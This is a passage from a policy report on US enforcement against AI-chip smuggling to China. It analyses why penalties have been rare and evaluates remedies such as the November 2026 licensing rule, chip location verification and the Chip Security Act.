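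The claim is less accurate for civil penalties. BIS imposes few of them over China, but Seagate, Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch all had to pay tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Large companies with American business seem fairly likely to pay once BIS has established a violation, although TSMC has not so far. The public mostly hears about companies that settled, so even this may overstate how likely they are to pay. For smuggled AI chips, "rarely" is too mild, since none of the civil penalties in the fiscal 2025 list or the 2026 settlements described above were for them.

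Since August 2025, the claim that violations are rarely punished has become outdated for charges, but not for convictions. Prosecutors have now charged people over goods worth between 6 and 20 per cent of the central estimate, up from nothing. If most of those charges end in convictions, it will no longer be fair to say that smuggling large shipments of AI chips is rarely punished, though this could remain true for small dealers.

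## Why penalties have been rare

Officials, senators and researchers have given at least seven reasons why so few violations end in a penalty, ranging from losing track of goods after the first sale to holding back for diplomatic reasons. A simpler possibility is that the penalties are only delayed. That needs testing first, because if it is right, there is much less left to explain.

### Are the penalties only late?

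The table measures each case from the first shipment with a known date. For chip cases still in court, it measures from when prosecutors say the exports or the scheme began.

| Case | First shipment | Charge | Years to charge | Penalty | Years to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATIC and McDonnell Douglas | Nov 1994 | Oct 1999 | 4.9 | May and Nov 2001 | 6.5 and 7.0 |
| Sun Microsystems | Feb 1997 | Jan 2002 | 5.0 | Dec 2003 | 6.8 |
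| Chitron (Wu and Wei) | May 2004 | 2008 | about 4 | 2011 | about 7 |
| Shih | Early 2014 | Jan 2018 | about 4 | 2021 | about 7 |
| Cadence | 2015 | July 2025 | about 10 | July 2025 | about 10 |
| Seagate | Aug 2020 | By Oct 2022 | about 2 | Apr 2023 | 2.7 |
| Applied Materials | Nov 2020 | Feb 2026 | 5.2 | Feb 2026 | 5.2 |
| ALX Solutions | After Oct 2022 | Aug 2025 | under 3 | None | – |
| Lui | Oct 2023 | Sept 2026 | 2.9 | None | – |
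| Super Micro | Oct 2023 | Mar 2026 | 2.4 | None | – |
| Gong and Yuan | Nov 2023 | Dec 2025 | 2.1 | None | – |
| Florida group | Oct 2024 | Nov 2025 | 1.1 | None | – |
| Hsu | Nov 2024 | By Oct 2025 | 0.9 | None reported | – |

In the seven finished cases, the median time from first shipment to penalty was nearly seven years. The first chip rule is a little over four years old, and only the Seagate case took less time than that. At the usual pace, there would be almost no penalties for AI chips yet, even if prosecutors eventually punished every smuggler.

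Delay does not make penalties rare in a steady trade, because each year brings the penalties for violations committed several years before:

Penalties this year = share punished × violations about seven years ago

The delay between an offence and its penalty matters for AI chips because the controls are new and the smuggling grew quickly. About 60 per cent of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate arrived in 2025. If penalties take as long as they have in the past, the people who sent those chips would be penalised around 2032.

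Prosecutors have brought charges in the chip cases faster than in most of the earlier ones, always within three years. The improvement may partly reflect how recent the rules are, because any slow cases would not have led to charges yet. No case under a rule from October 2022 can have taken more than about four years so far.

Older violations are a better test of whether delay explains the lack of penalties, because the time limit for bringing charges has passed. In November 2020, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapons laboratory, sought 49 Nvidia chips in a tender. Reporters described its purchases in 2023. The usual five-year limit for a sale made in November 2020 passed in November 2025, and no charge has become public. Delay is no longer a good explanation, though prosecutors may have had no case, since US law may not have covered every chip.

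Delay can also make the government lose a case altogether. Robert Hitt of McDonnell Douglas escaped trial because prosecutors were five weeks late, while officials charged Sun's subsidiary only a week before the deadline. Delay is the main reason so few people have been sentenced over AI chips, but it does not explain why the Chinese buyers of controlled goods mostly went unpunished for thirty years.

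### Detection after the first sale

Many cases came to light through luck or outsiders, as would be expected if officials rarely see what happens to goods after delivery. McDonnell Douglas discovered the machine tools in Nanchang on a visit, reporters found the Academy's tenders, and a Canadian research firm found TSMC's die inside Huawei's processor. In Operation Gatekeeper, a tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse, and an employee told them about the chips in Virginia. A speaker at a House hearing in February 2026 said BIS had learned of at least one case from a tech blog, according to a summary on Citizen Portal.

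There are exceptions. Agents stopped Hsu's baseboards in Atlanta because of faulty shipping information, and Commerce says its own monitoring led it to Megaspeed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows goods abroad mainly through end-use checks. It reports completing 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before the goods shipped. About a dozen officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, an average of roughly 135 each, or between two and three a week.

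Many countries are outside any officer's area. BIS sends two agents to each of these countries for about a week to make 25 to 30 checks, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff. Each country gets a visit every two or three years. Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China through Company-1 in a few weeks.

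The Senate staff also compared the checks with a surge in exports to Armenia. Four American chipmakers' exports there were almost 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, probably because traders were sending chips on to Russia. BIS did five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in neighbouring Georgia. This evidence is about Russia, but the same small group of officers looks for diversion to China.

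BIS's computers make the problem worse. The core systems date from 2006. Staff can search the licensing database for only one company at a time, and some fields require an exact match, so a search for "Inc." can miss a company entered as "Incorporated". This is a serious weakness because front companies often use new or slightly altered names. Investigators cannot search the text of documents in their case-file system. In 2022, BIS staff estimated that they spent 80 per cent of their time looking for data and 20 per cent analysing it. BIS told the subcommittee that a proper replacement would cost about $100 million.

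This explanation does not cover every case, because some fail after detection. Seagate announced publicly that it would go on supplying Huawei, so nobody had to detect anything. Officials knew in the 1990s that the National University of Defense Technology was a military institute with a misleading second name, but did not put it on the Entity List until 2015.

### Proving what a reseller knew

Each extra reseller gives the companies further up the chain another chance to claim ignorance. If this were the main obstacle to penalties, prosecutors should often lose jury trials or appeals for lack of proof.

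In the cases here, the government had more trouble with points of law than with proving knowledge. It lost against Hitt over the time limit for bringing charges, lost two counts each against Wu and Wei over who decides what the arms list covers, and nearly lost its main count against Shih over the meaning of "rated". In the two cases that went to a jury, the defendants' own e-mails made knowledge fairly easy to prove.

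However, prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and they prefer those with incriminating e-mails. Cases in which it was hard to prove what the seller knew would mostly never have been brought. The closed criminal inquiry into Applied Materials may be an example, since the company seems to have misread the rules. Sales to the Academy through Chinese shops and distributors probably include others.

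Proving knowledge is also less of an obstacle in civil cases, where exporters are usually strictly liable. Not knowing protects a company such as Lenovo, which thought it was making a domestic sale, much more than it protects the person who shipped the goods.

BIS also told the Senate staff in 2024 that it had never brought a case based on the "high probability" part of its definition of knowledge. Carlson points out that it used this standard against Cadence a year later. The law had not changed in between, so at least part of the earlier difficulty came from BIS's choice about how aggressively to enforce it.

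### Defendants and evidence abroad

In these cases, American courts punished almost only people and companies that were in the United States, travelled there or had American business to lose. Wu visited his Massachusetts office every year, while his company in Shenzhen refused to appear for trial. The only CATIC company that pleaded was in California. None of the military institutes or factories that received the goods has stood trial.

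The chip cases follow the same pattern. Two of the four people charged over the Super Micro servers are fugitives, and the Justice Department named no defendant from Fortune Global in the Houston case.

Evidence in China is also hard to get. Cadence did not arrange interviews with some of its employees there. In May 2026 a specialist named Fisher-Owens told Kharon that cooperation from Chinese companies was likely to become harder to get, because Beijing had recently told businesses to ignore US sanctions. BIS may also have trouble using the evidence it does get. According to the Senate report, a former official told House staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

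This explanation fits the record more consistently than any other, but it mostly explains who escapes penalties. A scheme that buys chips from an American warehouse needs somebody in America to place the order, and agents can arrest that person. A buyer in Malaysia who orders from a server maker in Taiwan may not need anyone in America, and the case then depends on other governments, which have their own laws and priorities. Singapore and Taiwan have each brought one known prosecution over diverted AI servers.

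### Investigators and overseas officers

Nearly everyone who has studied BIS thinks it has too few investigators. This table combines figures from several sources, which appear below it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191m | – | up 23% | $450m |
| BIS posts | 585 | – | – | 1,077 |
| Enforcement budget | – | $87m | $122m | $301m |
| Enforcement posts | – | – | 299 | 669 |
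| Officers abroad | 11 | 12 | 25 posts | 65 posts |

The 2024 budget and number of officers come from the Senate subcommittee, and the number of posts comes from GAO. The number of officers for 2025 comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and that year's enforcement budget comes from Peters. The other enforcement figures come from Kessler, and the rest of the 2027 request comes from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

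The 11 officers in 2024 worked in nine places, including China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and India, so BIS had between five and seven officers in the parts of Asia that matter most for chips. A single officer covered South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Megaspeed alone was importing more than $200 million of Nvidia hardware a month into that region.

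Sources disagree about how well Congress has funded the bureau. The Senate staff wrote that the bureau's budget for core export work had been flat since 2010 after inflation, while the number of licences it handled had doubled. GAO found that total funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while posts rose from 403 to 585. GAO's total appears not to be adjusted for inflation, and it includes a new office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains. About 60 per cent of the growth came in 2022 and 2023, and the bureau spent that money mainly on the new office and on controls against Russia. Both accounts are therefore consistent with the bureau having received little new money for catching chip smugglers.

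In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency funding from BIS, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senators called this illegal. But by June the Trump administration was asking Congress for $303 million for the bureau, which would have paid for nearly 200 more agents. Congress approved a smaller increase of 23 per cent for 2026.

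The bureau also had 101 fewer employees in spring 2026 than in 2024, a fall of 19 per cent, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics. Most of the losses that Bloomberg could trace were outside enforcement. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the licensing and rule-writing unit had left, as had about half of the 85 or so in the supply-chain office. These departures can still slow investigations, because agents need engineers to determine whether a chip required a licence. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

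For 2027, BIS wants 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and help with cases, and 40 more officers abroad. The agents and overseas officers would cost $151.9 million, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, or about $460,000 for each new post. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of the new agents (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). That depends on finding more companies like Cadence and Applied Materials, because small smugglers seldom have much money to pay fines.

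Gregory Dunlap, who used to run BIS's Los Angeles field office, expects more money to bring more and faster investigations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). Kessler, who was asking for money at the time, told Congress that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

A shortage of agents explains the older cases less well. In 1995 Commerce waited seven months to investigate the diverted machine tools, and headquarters then refused its agents' request for a denial order, a decision that more agents would not have changed.

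End-use checks rose by 60 per cent between fiscal 2022 and 2025, while convictions rose by only 12 per cent. Convictions come years after the checks that lead to them, so this gap is weak evidence against hiring more staff. GAO found that BIS has no long-term plan for how many staff it needs, so nobody knows whether 669 enforcement posts would be enough. Kessler's request would roughly double the unit, which he said should be "orders of magnitude larger".

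### The bureau's other job

BIS's stated mission includes promoting American technological leadership and economic objectives as well as protecting national security. Critics suspect that the bureau is reluctant to punish exporters because it also approves exports.

The machine tool case supports them, since Commerce officials argued for the sale to CATIC and later played down the diversion. The relaxed computer controls of 1996 also relied on exporters to judge their own customers.

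The Senate report contains newer evidence. When the subcommittee asked for records on how BIS dealt with four chipmakers, BIS warned that the requests might discourage the companies from cooperating voluntarily. The subcommittee's staff pointed out that a regulator was asking Congress for less scrutiny of the companies it regulated. BIS's worry had some basis, because it needs information from these companies, but that need also gives them some influence over how strictly BIS treats them.

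If the bureau's licensing role were a major reason penalties are rare, penalties should rise when the bureau becomes less friendly to trade. It became less friendly in 2025, though not always deliberately. MarineLink reported that one official called the licence backlog the longest in more than three decades. BIS says it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of the year, compared with more than 2,100 under Biden, most of them for sales to SMIC and Huawei. Civil fines also rose sharply that year. But the biggest, Cadence's, was for sales that began in 2015, and the investigation was under way long before the licensing policy changed.

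The bureau also fined Applied Materials the legal maximum, although the company is one of the country's most important exporters. A conflict between promoting trade and policing it probably explains some of the slow responses in the 1990s. It explains much less about the treatment of smugglers, because no part of Commerce has any reason to promote them.

### Settlements and voluntary compliance

A preference for settlements can make trials rare and spare individuals, as it did in the Seagate and Applied Materials cases, but it cannot by itself make penalties rare, because settlements are penalties. A preference for voluntary compliance could reduce the number of penalties more, if officials respond to violations they know about with advice instead of penalties.

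After an unfavourable end-use check, agents visit the exporter to find out what it knew. A BIS official told the Senate staff that if the violation was innocent, agents try to "knowledge them up" and expect more care next time. BIS also publishes guidelines for company compliance programmes but does not require companies to follow them. None of the four large chipmakers the subcommittee examined followed them fully. Between October 2021 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies.

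FDD (2026) similarly criticizes the guidance on diversion that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which it considers less effective because the guidance was not binding. BIS responds that voluntary cooperation lets it ask companies for specific changes quickly, without writing a rule that has to suit both manufacturers and distributors. The Senate staff agreed that the chipmakers responded quickly to such requests, but thought companies of their size should have taken many of the steps without being asked.

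The subcommittee also found that BIS had not imposed significant fines. This finding was too harsh, because BIS had fined Seagate $300 million the year before. But officials promised in January 2024 that more large fines would come soon, and none followed in the next 11 months.

None of this applies to people like Hsu. Smugglers do not report themselves or ask for a review of their compliance programmes, and the public record shows no case in which BIS let a known chip smuggler off with a warning letter. Leniency is a reasonable explanation for why so few ordinary exporters pay penalties, but a poor one for why penalties for smuggling AI chips have been rare.

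### Diplomacy and business interests

The clearest evidence that diplomacy holds back enforcement comes from the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to many companies partly owned by firms on it, which would have made it harder for those firms to trade through new subsidiaries. Days later China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and cited the rule as one reason. The United States then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

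New listings stopped at about the same time. BIS added 465 entries in 2023 and 142 in 2025, but none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, according to a letter from Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Warren cited a Reuters report that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had identified as security risks, including DeepSeek. Warren is a leading critic of the administration, but anyone can check the list. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also sees export controls in this period as more of a foreign-policy tool and less of a purely national security measure.

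Between October 2025 and July 2026, prosecutors announced the Houston, Florida and Super Micro cases, and BIS fined Applied Materials and Bosch, so diplomacy did not restrain all enforcement. Political appointees decide whether to list a Chinese company, and China notices a listing immediately. An indictment of a reseller in Texas goes through a grand jury and a court, and causes Beijing much less trouble. Diplomacy therefore helps to explain why buyers in China escape even the penalties that do not require an arrest.

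It is harder to test whether business interests have kept penalties rare. BIS suspended the export bans it imposed on Seagate and Applied Materials, which spared both companies serious damage, but it also collected large penalties from them. The most serious allegation, which former officials made to CBS News and the Commerce Department denies, is that the department's leaders failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

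### What a trader stands to lose

Rare penalties can still deter if they are large enough. For a trader who cares only about money, smuggling a consignment pays if the margin on it is greater than the expected penalty:

Expected penalty = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a trader buys $1 million worth of chips, about 33 at $30,000 each, and the penalty is the civil maximum of twice their value, or $2 million. The chances below are the shares of all smuggled value covered by charges and guilty pleas, under the range of assumptions used earlier. The last column shows the results if Congress doubled the maximum.

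| Chance of a penalty | Basis | Expected penalty | With a doubled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Hsu's plea only | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 4% | Hsu's and Sun's pleas | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| 6% | All charges and pleas, low figure for Super Micro | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| 20% | All charges and pleas, high figure for Super Micro | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The trader's margin is uncertain. At the top of Epoch AI's range of resale prices, it would be $500,000 to $1 million before the trader pays brokers and shippers. Grunewald and Fist found almost no markup, so a markup of 10 per cent, or $100,000, is a reasonable low estimate.

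With a margin of $500,000, smuggling is profitable in every row at the present maximum penalty, and doubling the maximum makes it unprofitable only in the last row. With a margin of $100,000, smuggling is profitable in the first two rows and loses money in the others. Smuggling breaks even when the chance of being penalised equals the margin divided by the penalty, which is 25 per cent for the higher margin and 5 per cent for the lower one.

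The chance of a penalty matters most, because it is the least certain of the three inputs. Its highest value in the table is 50 times its lowest. The margin varies about tenfold, from 10 to 100 per cent, and the penalty about sevenfold, from the 27 per cent of the goods' value that Seagate paid to the 200 per cent that Applied Materials paid. Deterrence also depends on the chance that traders believe they face, and a small dealer who has never heard of anyone being arrested may think it is close to zero.

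This calculation leaves out several things, including delay and prison. Penalties come late, which weakens deterrence. A trader who discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year would count a penalty seven years away at about half its size. Prison strengthens deterrence. Somebody who would pay $200,000 to avoid each year in prison would treat a five-year sentence as an extra $1 million penalty. That is large compared with a $1 million consignment but trivial compared with Hsu's $50 million, so prison deters the biggest smugglers less, relative to their profits.

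A trader in Shenzhen may never be fined or imprisoned, but can still lose the goods. A trader who makes a 50 per cent profit on cost breaks even when agents confiscate one consignment in three, because each loss cancels the profit from two successful consignments. Agents stopped about two-thirds of Hsu's chips by value. Few smugglers can have lost such a large share, or the trade would not have grown as it did.

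### How the explanations rank

Delay is the main reason so few people have been sentenced for smuggling AI chips. Poor detection is the strongest of the other explanations, because the rest matter only once officials know about a shipment, and officials have often found out by luck. Poor detection also lowers the chance of being caught, which is the least certain part of any estimate of deterrence.

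The difficulty of reaching suspects and evidence abroad ranks second. The shortage of investigators ranks third. It makes detection worse and cases slower, but some of the worst failures on record were decisions by people who already had the facts. Diplomacy and business interests rank fourth, because the evidence that they influenced the Entity List is good but the evidence that they influenced investigations is disputed. The need to prove knowledge ranks fifth, since BIS could have used a broader standard but did not. The bureau's trade role and its preference for voluntary compliance rank last for smuggled chips, though both would rank higher for large exporters.

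It is disputed whether Commerce dropped most of the 50 or 60 investigations that an anonymous source described to CBS. If it did, officials had detected far more cases than they pursued. Business interests would then rank first among these reasons, and detection would matter less than it appears to.

The people closest to the problem disagree mainly about how far a lack of money or a lack of willingness is to blame. Kessler and Peters blame limited resources, and Peters also thinks the maximum fines are too low. The Senate staff accepted that BIS needed more money but said it had also failed to use its powers. Warren blames the bureau's current leaders. Nvidia says that no company can stop smuggling alone, while the Senate staff found that large chipmakers were not following even the voluntary guidelines. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) is more concerned about companies that want to comply,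 because Commerce is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

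## Remedies tested against the cases

In early December 2026, only one of the main remedies for chip smuggling was in force, a BIS rule that extends licensing to more countries and to rented computing power. Congress was close to passing a bill on verifying where chips are. Stricter checks on buyers, rewards for informants and higher fines were still mostly proposals, and most of the extra agents BIS wanted had not yet been added.

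### The rule of 19 November 2026

Exporters now need a licence to send restricted AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule exempts qualifying recipients and users with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, but the exporter must report the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster.

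The rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. Their own subsidiaries abroad have needed a licence to buy restricted chips since November 2023, as BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But a Malaysian cloud company could buy the chips freely and rent them to a Chinese customer. Now a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is:

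12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 eight-chip servers, worth about $17 million at the price Alan Hsu paid Lenovo. It is equivalent to about 300 B200s or 5,070 H20s.

A Chinese company can still do serious work below the limit. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are H100s with slower links. At the same speed per chip, 758 H100s would need about five months for the same training. BIS counts linked data centres that share work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. But a customer might avoid it by renting from several unconnected operators.

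BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that BIS issued the rule just as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. The US could use the rule in bargaining with China, as it did in 2025 with the rule on companies partly owned by listed firms.

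### What the new licences would have changed

The limit on rentals affects more computing power than any other remedy here. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. INF Tech's arrangement in Indonesia involved about 2,300 Blackwell chips, more than seven times the new limit. But closing off rentals could increase smuggling, which rose after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

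A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would help only when a cloud company was willing to lose the customer.

Megaspeed would have needed licences for its billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and BIS could have asked about its owners and customers before anything shipped. Super Micro would have needed licences for its sales to Company-1 if that firm was in one of the five countries. But the group could have supported the applications with the same false leases it allegedly used on Super Micro's compliance staff. Commerce might then have approved them, as it did in 1994 when it licensed machine tools for a factory that did not exist.

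The rule may help prosecutors more than it stops liars. Until November, sending an H100 to Malaysia was illegal only if the sender knew it would go on to a prohibited place or user. Now sending one there without a licence is itself a violation, unless the exemption applies. If the same events happened today, Yih-Shyan Liaw could not defend himself by saying he thought the servers were staying in Singapore, though prosecutors would still have to prove wilfulness.

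The rule is less of a threat to small smugglers. Hsu told Lenovo that one order was for a company in Thailand, a claim that would now raise the question of a licence. But a smuggler who labels H200s as adapters will not apply for one. The rule also does not cover Japan, where Liaw allegedly found a company to place orders for Megaspeed. The exemption for American firms is another possible weakness, since Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American. A similar front company could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Malaysia, and BIS would have to detect the lie from the exporter's report.

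The rule also makes it harder for foundries to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip. If that presumption had applied in 2023, TSMC would have needed a licence, or much stronger evidence about what the dies were, to make them for Sophgo.

### How a chip can show where it is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume someone can check what happens to a chip after the sale, but don't provide a way to do it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method that would use the secret key inside each advanced chip, which lets the chip prove its identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

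Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so:

Maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (milliseconds)

A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km, because the operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

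Reply times vary even for chips that are where they should be, because computers and networks add delays of their own. The check has to accept the slowest of these legitimate replies, and each extra millisecond allowed lets a smuggled chip be about 100 km farther away without being detected, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulations of chips with built-in 5G radios, legitimate reply times varied by about 39 milliseconds over ordinary 5G, enough to hide a move of some 3,900 km. A special low-delay configuration cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not northern Vietnam from southern China.

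Engineers have built a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly come to Blackwell chips first. Nvidia's existing fleet-management software is optional, so a smuggler would not install it, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that the operator can disable or remove it. The software is more useful to honest owners who want to show that they still have their chips.

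Location checks also cannot find chips while they are boxed up, which is how smugglers move them, so the checks work only if a missed response is treated as a warning. If Company-1 had been required to connect every server within a month of delivery, Super Micro would have known by mid-June 2025 that $510 million worth of servers had never connected. The dummy servers that the group allegedly prepared for the August audit would have been useless, because an empty case cannot sign a message. DeepSeek's suppliers reportedly installed servers in South-East Asia before taking them apart, so those chips would have passed at first and then stopped responding.

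The check would not have kept the first shipment out of China or brought it back in either case. But it could have led a seller to stop the next one, and the serial numbers would have identified the original buyer.

In a simpler test that needs no network, inspectors pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would disrupt data centres very little, since they already replace faulty chips. Company-1 would have struggled to comply. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would have to recognise a chip with a false label.

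### The Chip Security Act

The bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on restricted chips. Later drafts are looser. One published by the House Rules Committee also accepts periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that control the chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets Commerce choose the method and gives it a year. An amendment from June, also published by the House Rules Committee (2026), kept the one-year deadline. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to require them.

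The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill the day before. The House's final version included the Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block legal sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but would not help find smuggled chips.

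The Act's effect depends heavily on which method Commerce chooses. Scheduled audits would have had little effect on the Super Micro scheme, in which the group allegedly staged dummies for two inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, rightly objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. The most useful provision in the March text may be the duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, since a chip that stopped responding would then have to be reported.

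### Checks on buyers

Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable when a reseller diverts chips unless they know, or have reason to know, that it plans to do so. The November rule goes further by requiring data centres, foreign foundries and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers. It does not clearly cover a domestic sale like Lenovo's to Hao Global.

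Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters search company records for hidden owners and compare each order with the customer's line of business. Independent auditors would then check whether the exporters had done so, but BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors. A few large distributors supply a much larger and more scattered group of resellers, so starting with the distributors would make sense.

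Even simple checks on a customer's address or line of business would have raised doubts about Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Cadence's customer in Changsha. One company's compliance staff allegedly thwarted a $170 million order from English, Kelly and Zheng, which is direct evidence that checks can work.

Checks fail when the seller's own people want the deal. Prosecutors say that Liaw looked for another buyer because Megaspeed would not pass Super Micro's checks, and that Brian Raymond knew where his chips were going. Checks would not have helped with Seagate or Applied Materials either, because both companies knew who their customers were.

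### Rewards and higher fines

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025. It would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. It is not among the three export-control bills that The Business Times lists in the defence package, and Congress does not appear to have passed it separately.

Rewards suit these cases because an insider usually knew of or suspected the wrongdoing, as at Chitron, Cadence and the New Jersey warehouse. A reward of 10 per cent of Cadence's $95.3 million civil penalty would have paid an employee $9.5 million.

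A small reseller may have no money left to pay a fine, so a reward based on that fine would be worth little. BIS could pay informants from a common fund instead. The bureau would also need people to follow up the tips, and Kessler says his officials already have more leads than they can handle.

Higher fines would change less. The increase David Peters wants could have raised Applied Materials' penalty but not Seagate's, and people in Shenzhen can ignore a fine of any size.

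The table gives a rough judgement of what each of the other remedies would have done if it had been in force at the time. It assumes that the allegations in unfinished cases are true, and that a chip's failure to respond to a location check counts as a warning.

| Case | November 2026 rule | Location checks | Buyer checks | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chitron | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Exposed sooner |
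| Shih | No effect | No effect | Probably stopped | Little effect |
| Cadence | No effect | No effect | Probably stopped | Exposed sooner |
| Seagate, Applied Materials | No effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| TSMC's dies for Sophgo | Probably stopped | No effect | Exposed sooner | Unclear |
| Hsu | Made harder | Exposed sooner | Probably stopped | Exposed sooner |
| Super Micro | Made harder | Exposed sooner | Little effect | Exposed sooner |
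| INF Tech's rented chips | Licence needed | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Cost, security and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the prototype on H100s supports his account.

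Cost is not a strong objection to the basic version either. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chip's built-in software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmark servers. At Hsu's price, $12.5 million would buy fewer than 550 chips.

Security is a more serious concern. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that back doors and remote off-switches in chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. A location check requires neither of these. It reveals a chip's identity and its rough distance from the landmark servers, which may be commercially sensitive, but not the data the chip is processing. Attackers could still break into those servers and falsify the results.

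Some researchers propose chips that stop working when they fail a check, and Reber's objection applies more strongly to these. Rajaraman and colleagues set their cut-off so that about one honest reply in 1,000 fails. With hourly checks, an honest chip would fail about nine times a year. They therefore suggest suspending the chip until it next passes instead of disabling it permanently, but even a temporary suspension might disrupt a long training run.

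China's suspicion of tracking is already affecting trade. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. A year later Beijing denounced the chip bills before Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The Act would apply to chips exported to any foreign country, so it could put Chinese companies off buying H200s legally. Commerce could reduce that problem by concentrating location checks on chips exported to South-East Asia, because finding one of those in China is evidence of a crime.

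The controls are meant to prevent some sales, since every diverted server was also a sale for Nvidia. The burden on honest buyers in the five countries newly subject to licensing is harder to dismiss. They now have to wait for licenses from a bureau with a long backlog, while their American competitors are exempt.

### Whether weaker chips are enough

These remedies would matter much less if Chinese companies could do just as well without restricted chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that they largely can, and that controls on hardware are therefore futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that China's Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which were then legal to sell in China. The company saved computing power by using a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model at a time, and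 less precise numbers, and it split the work efficiently across many chips. The model outperformed other openly released models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests.

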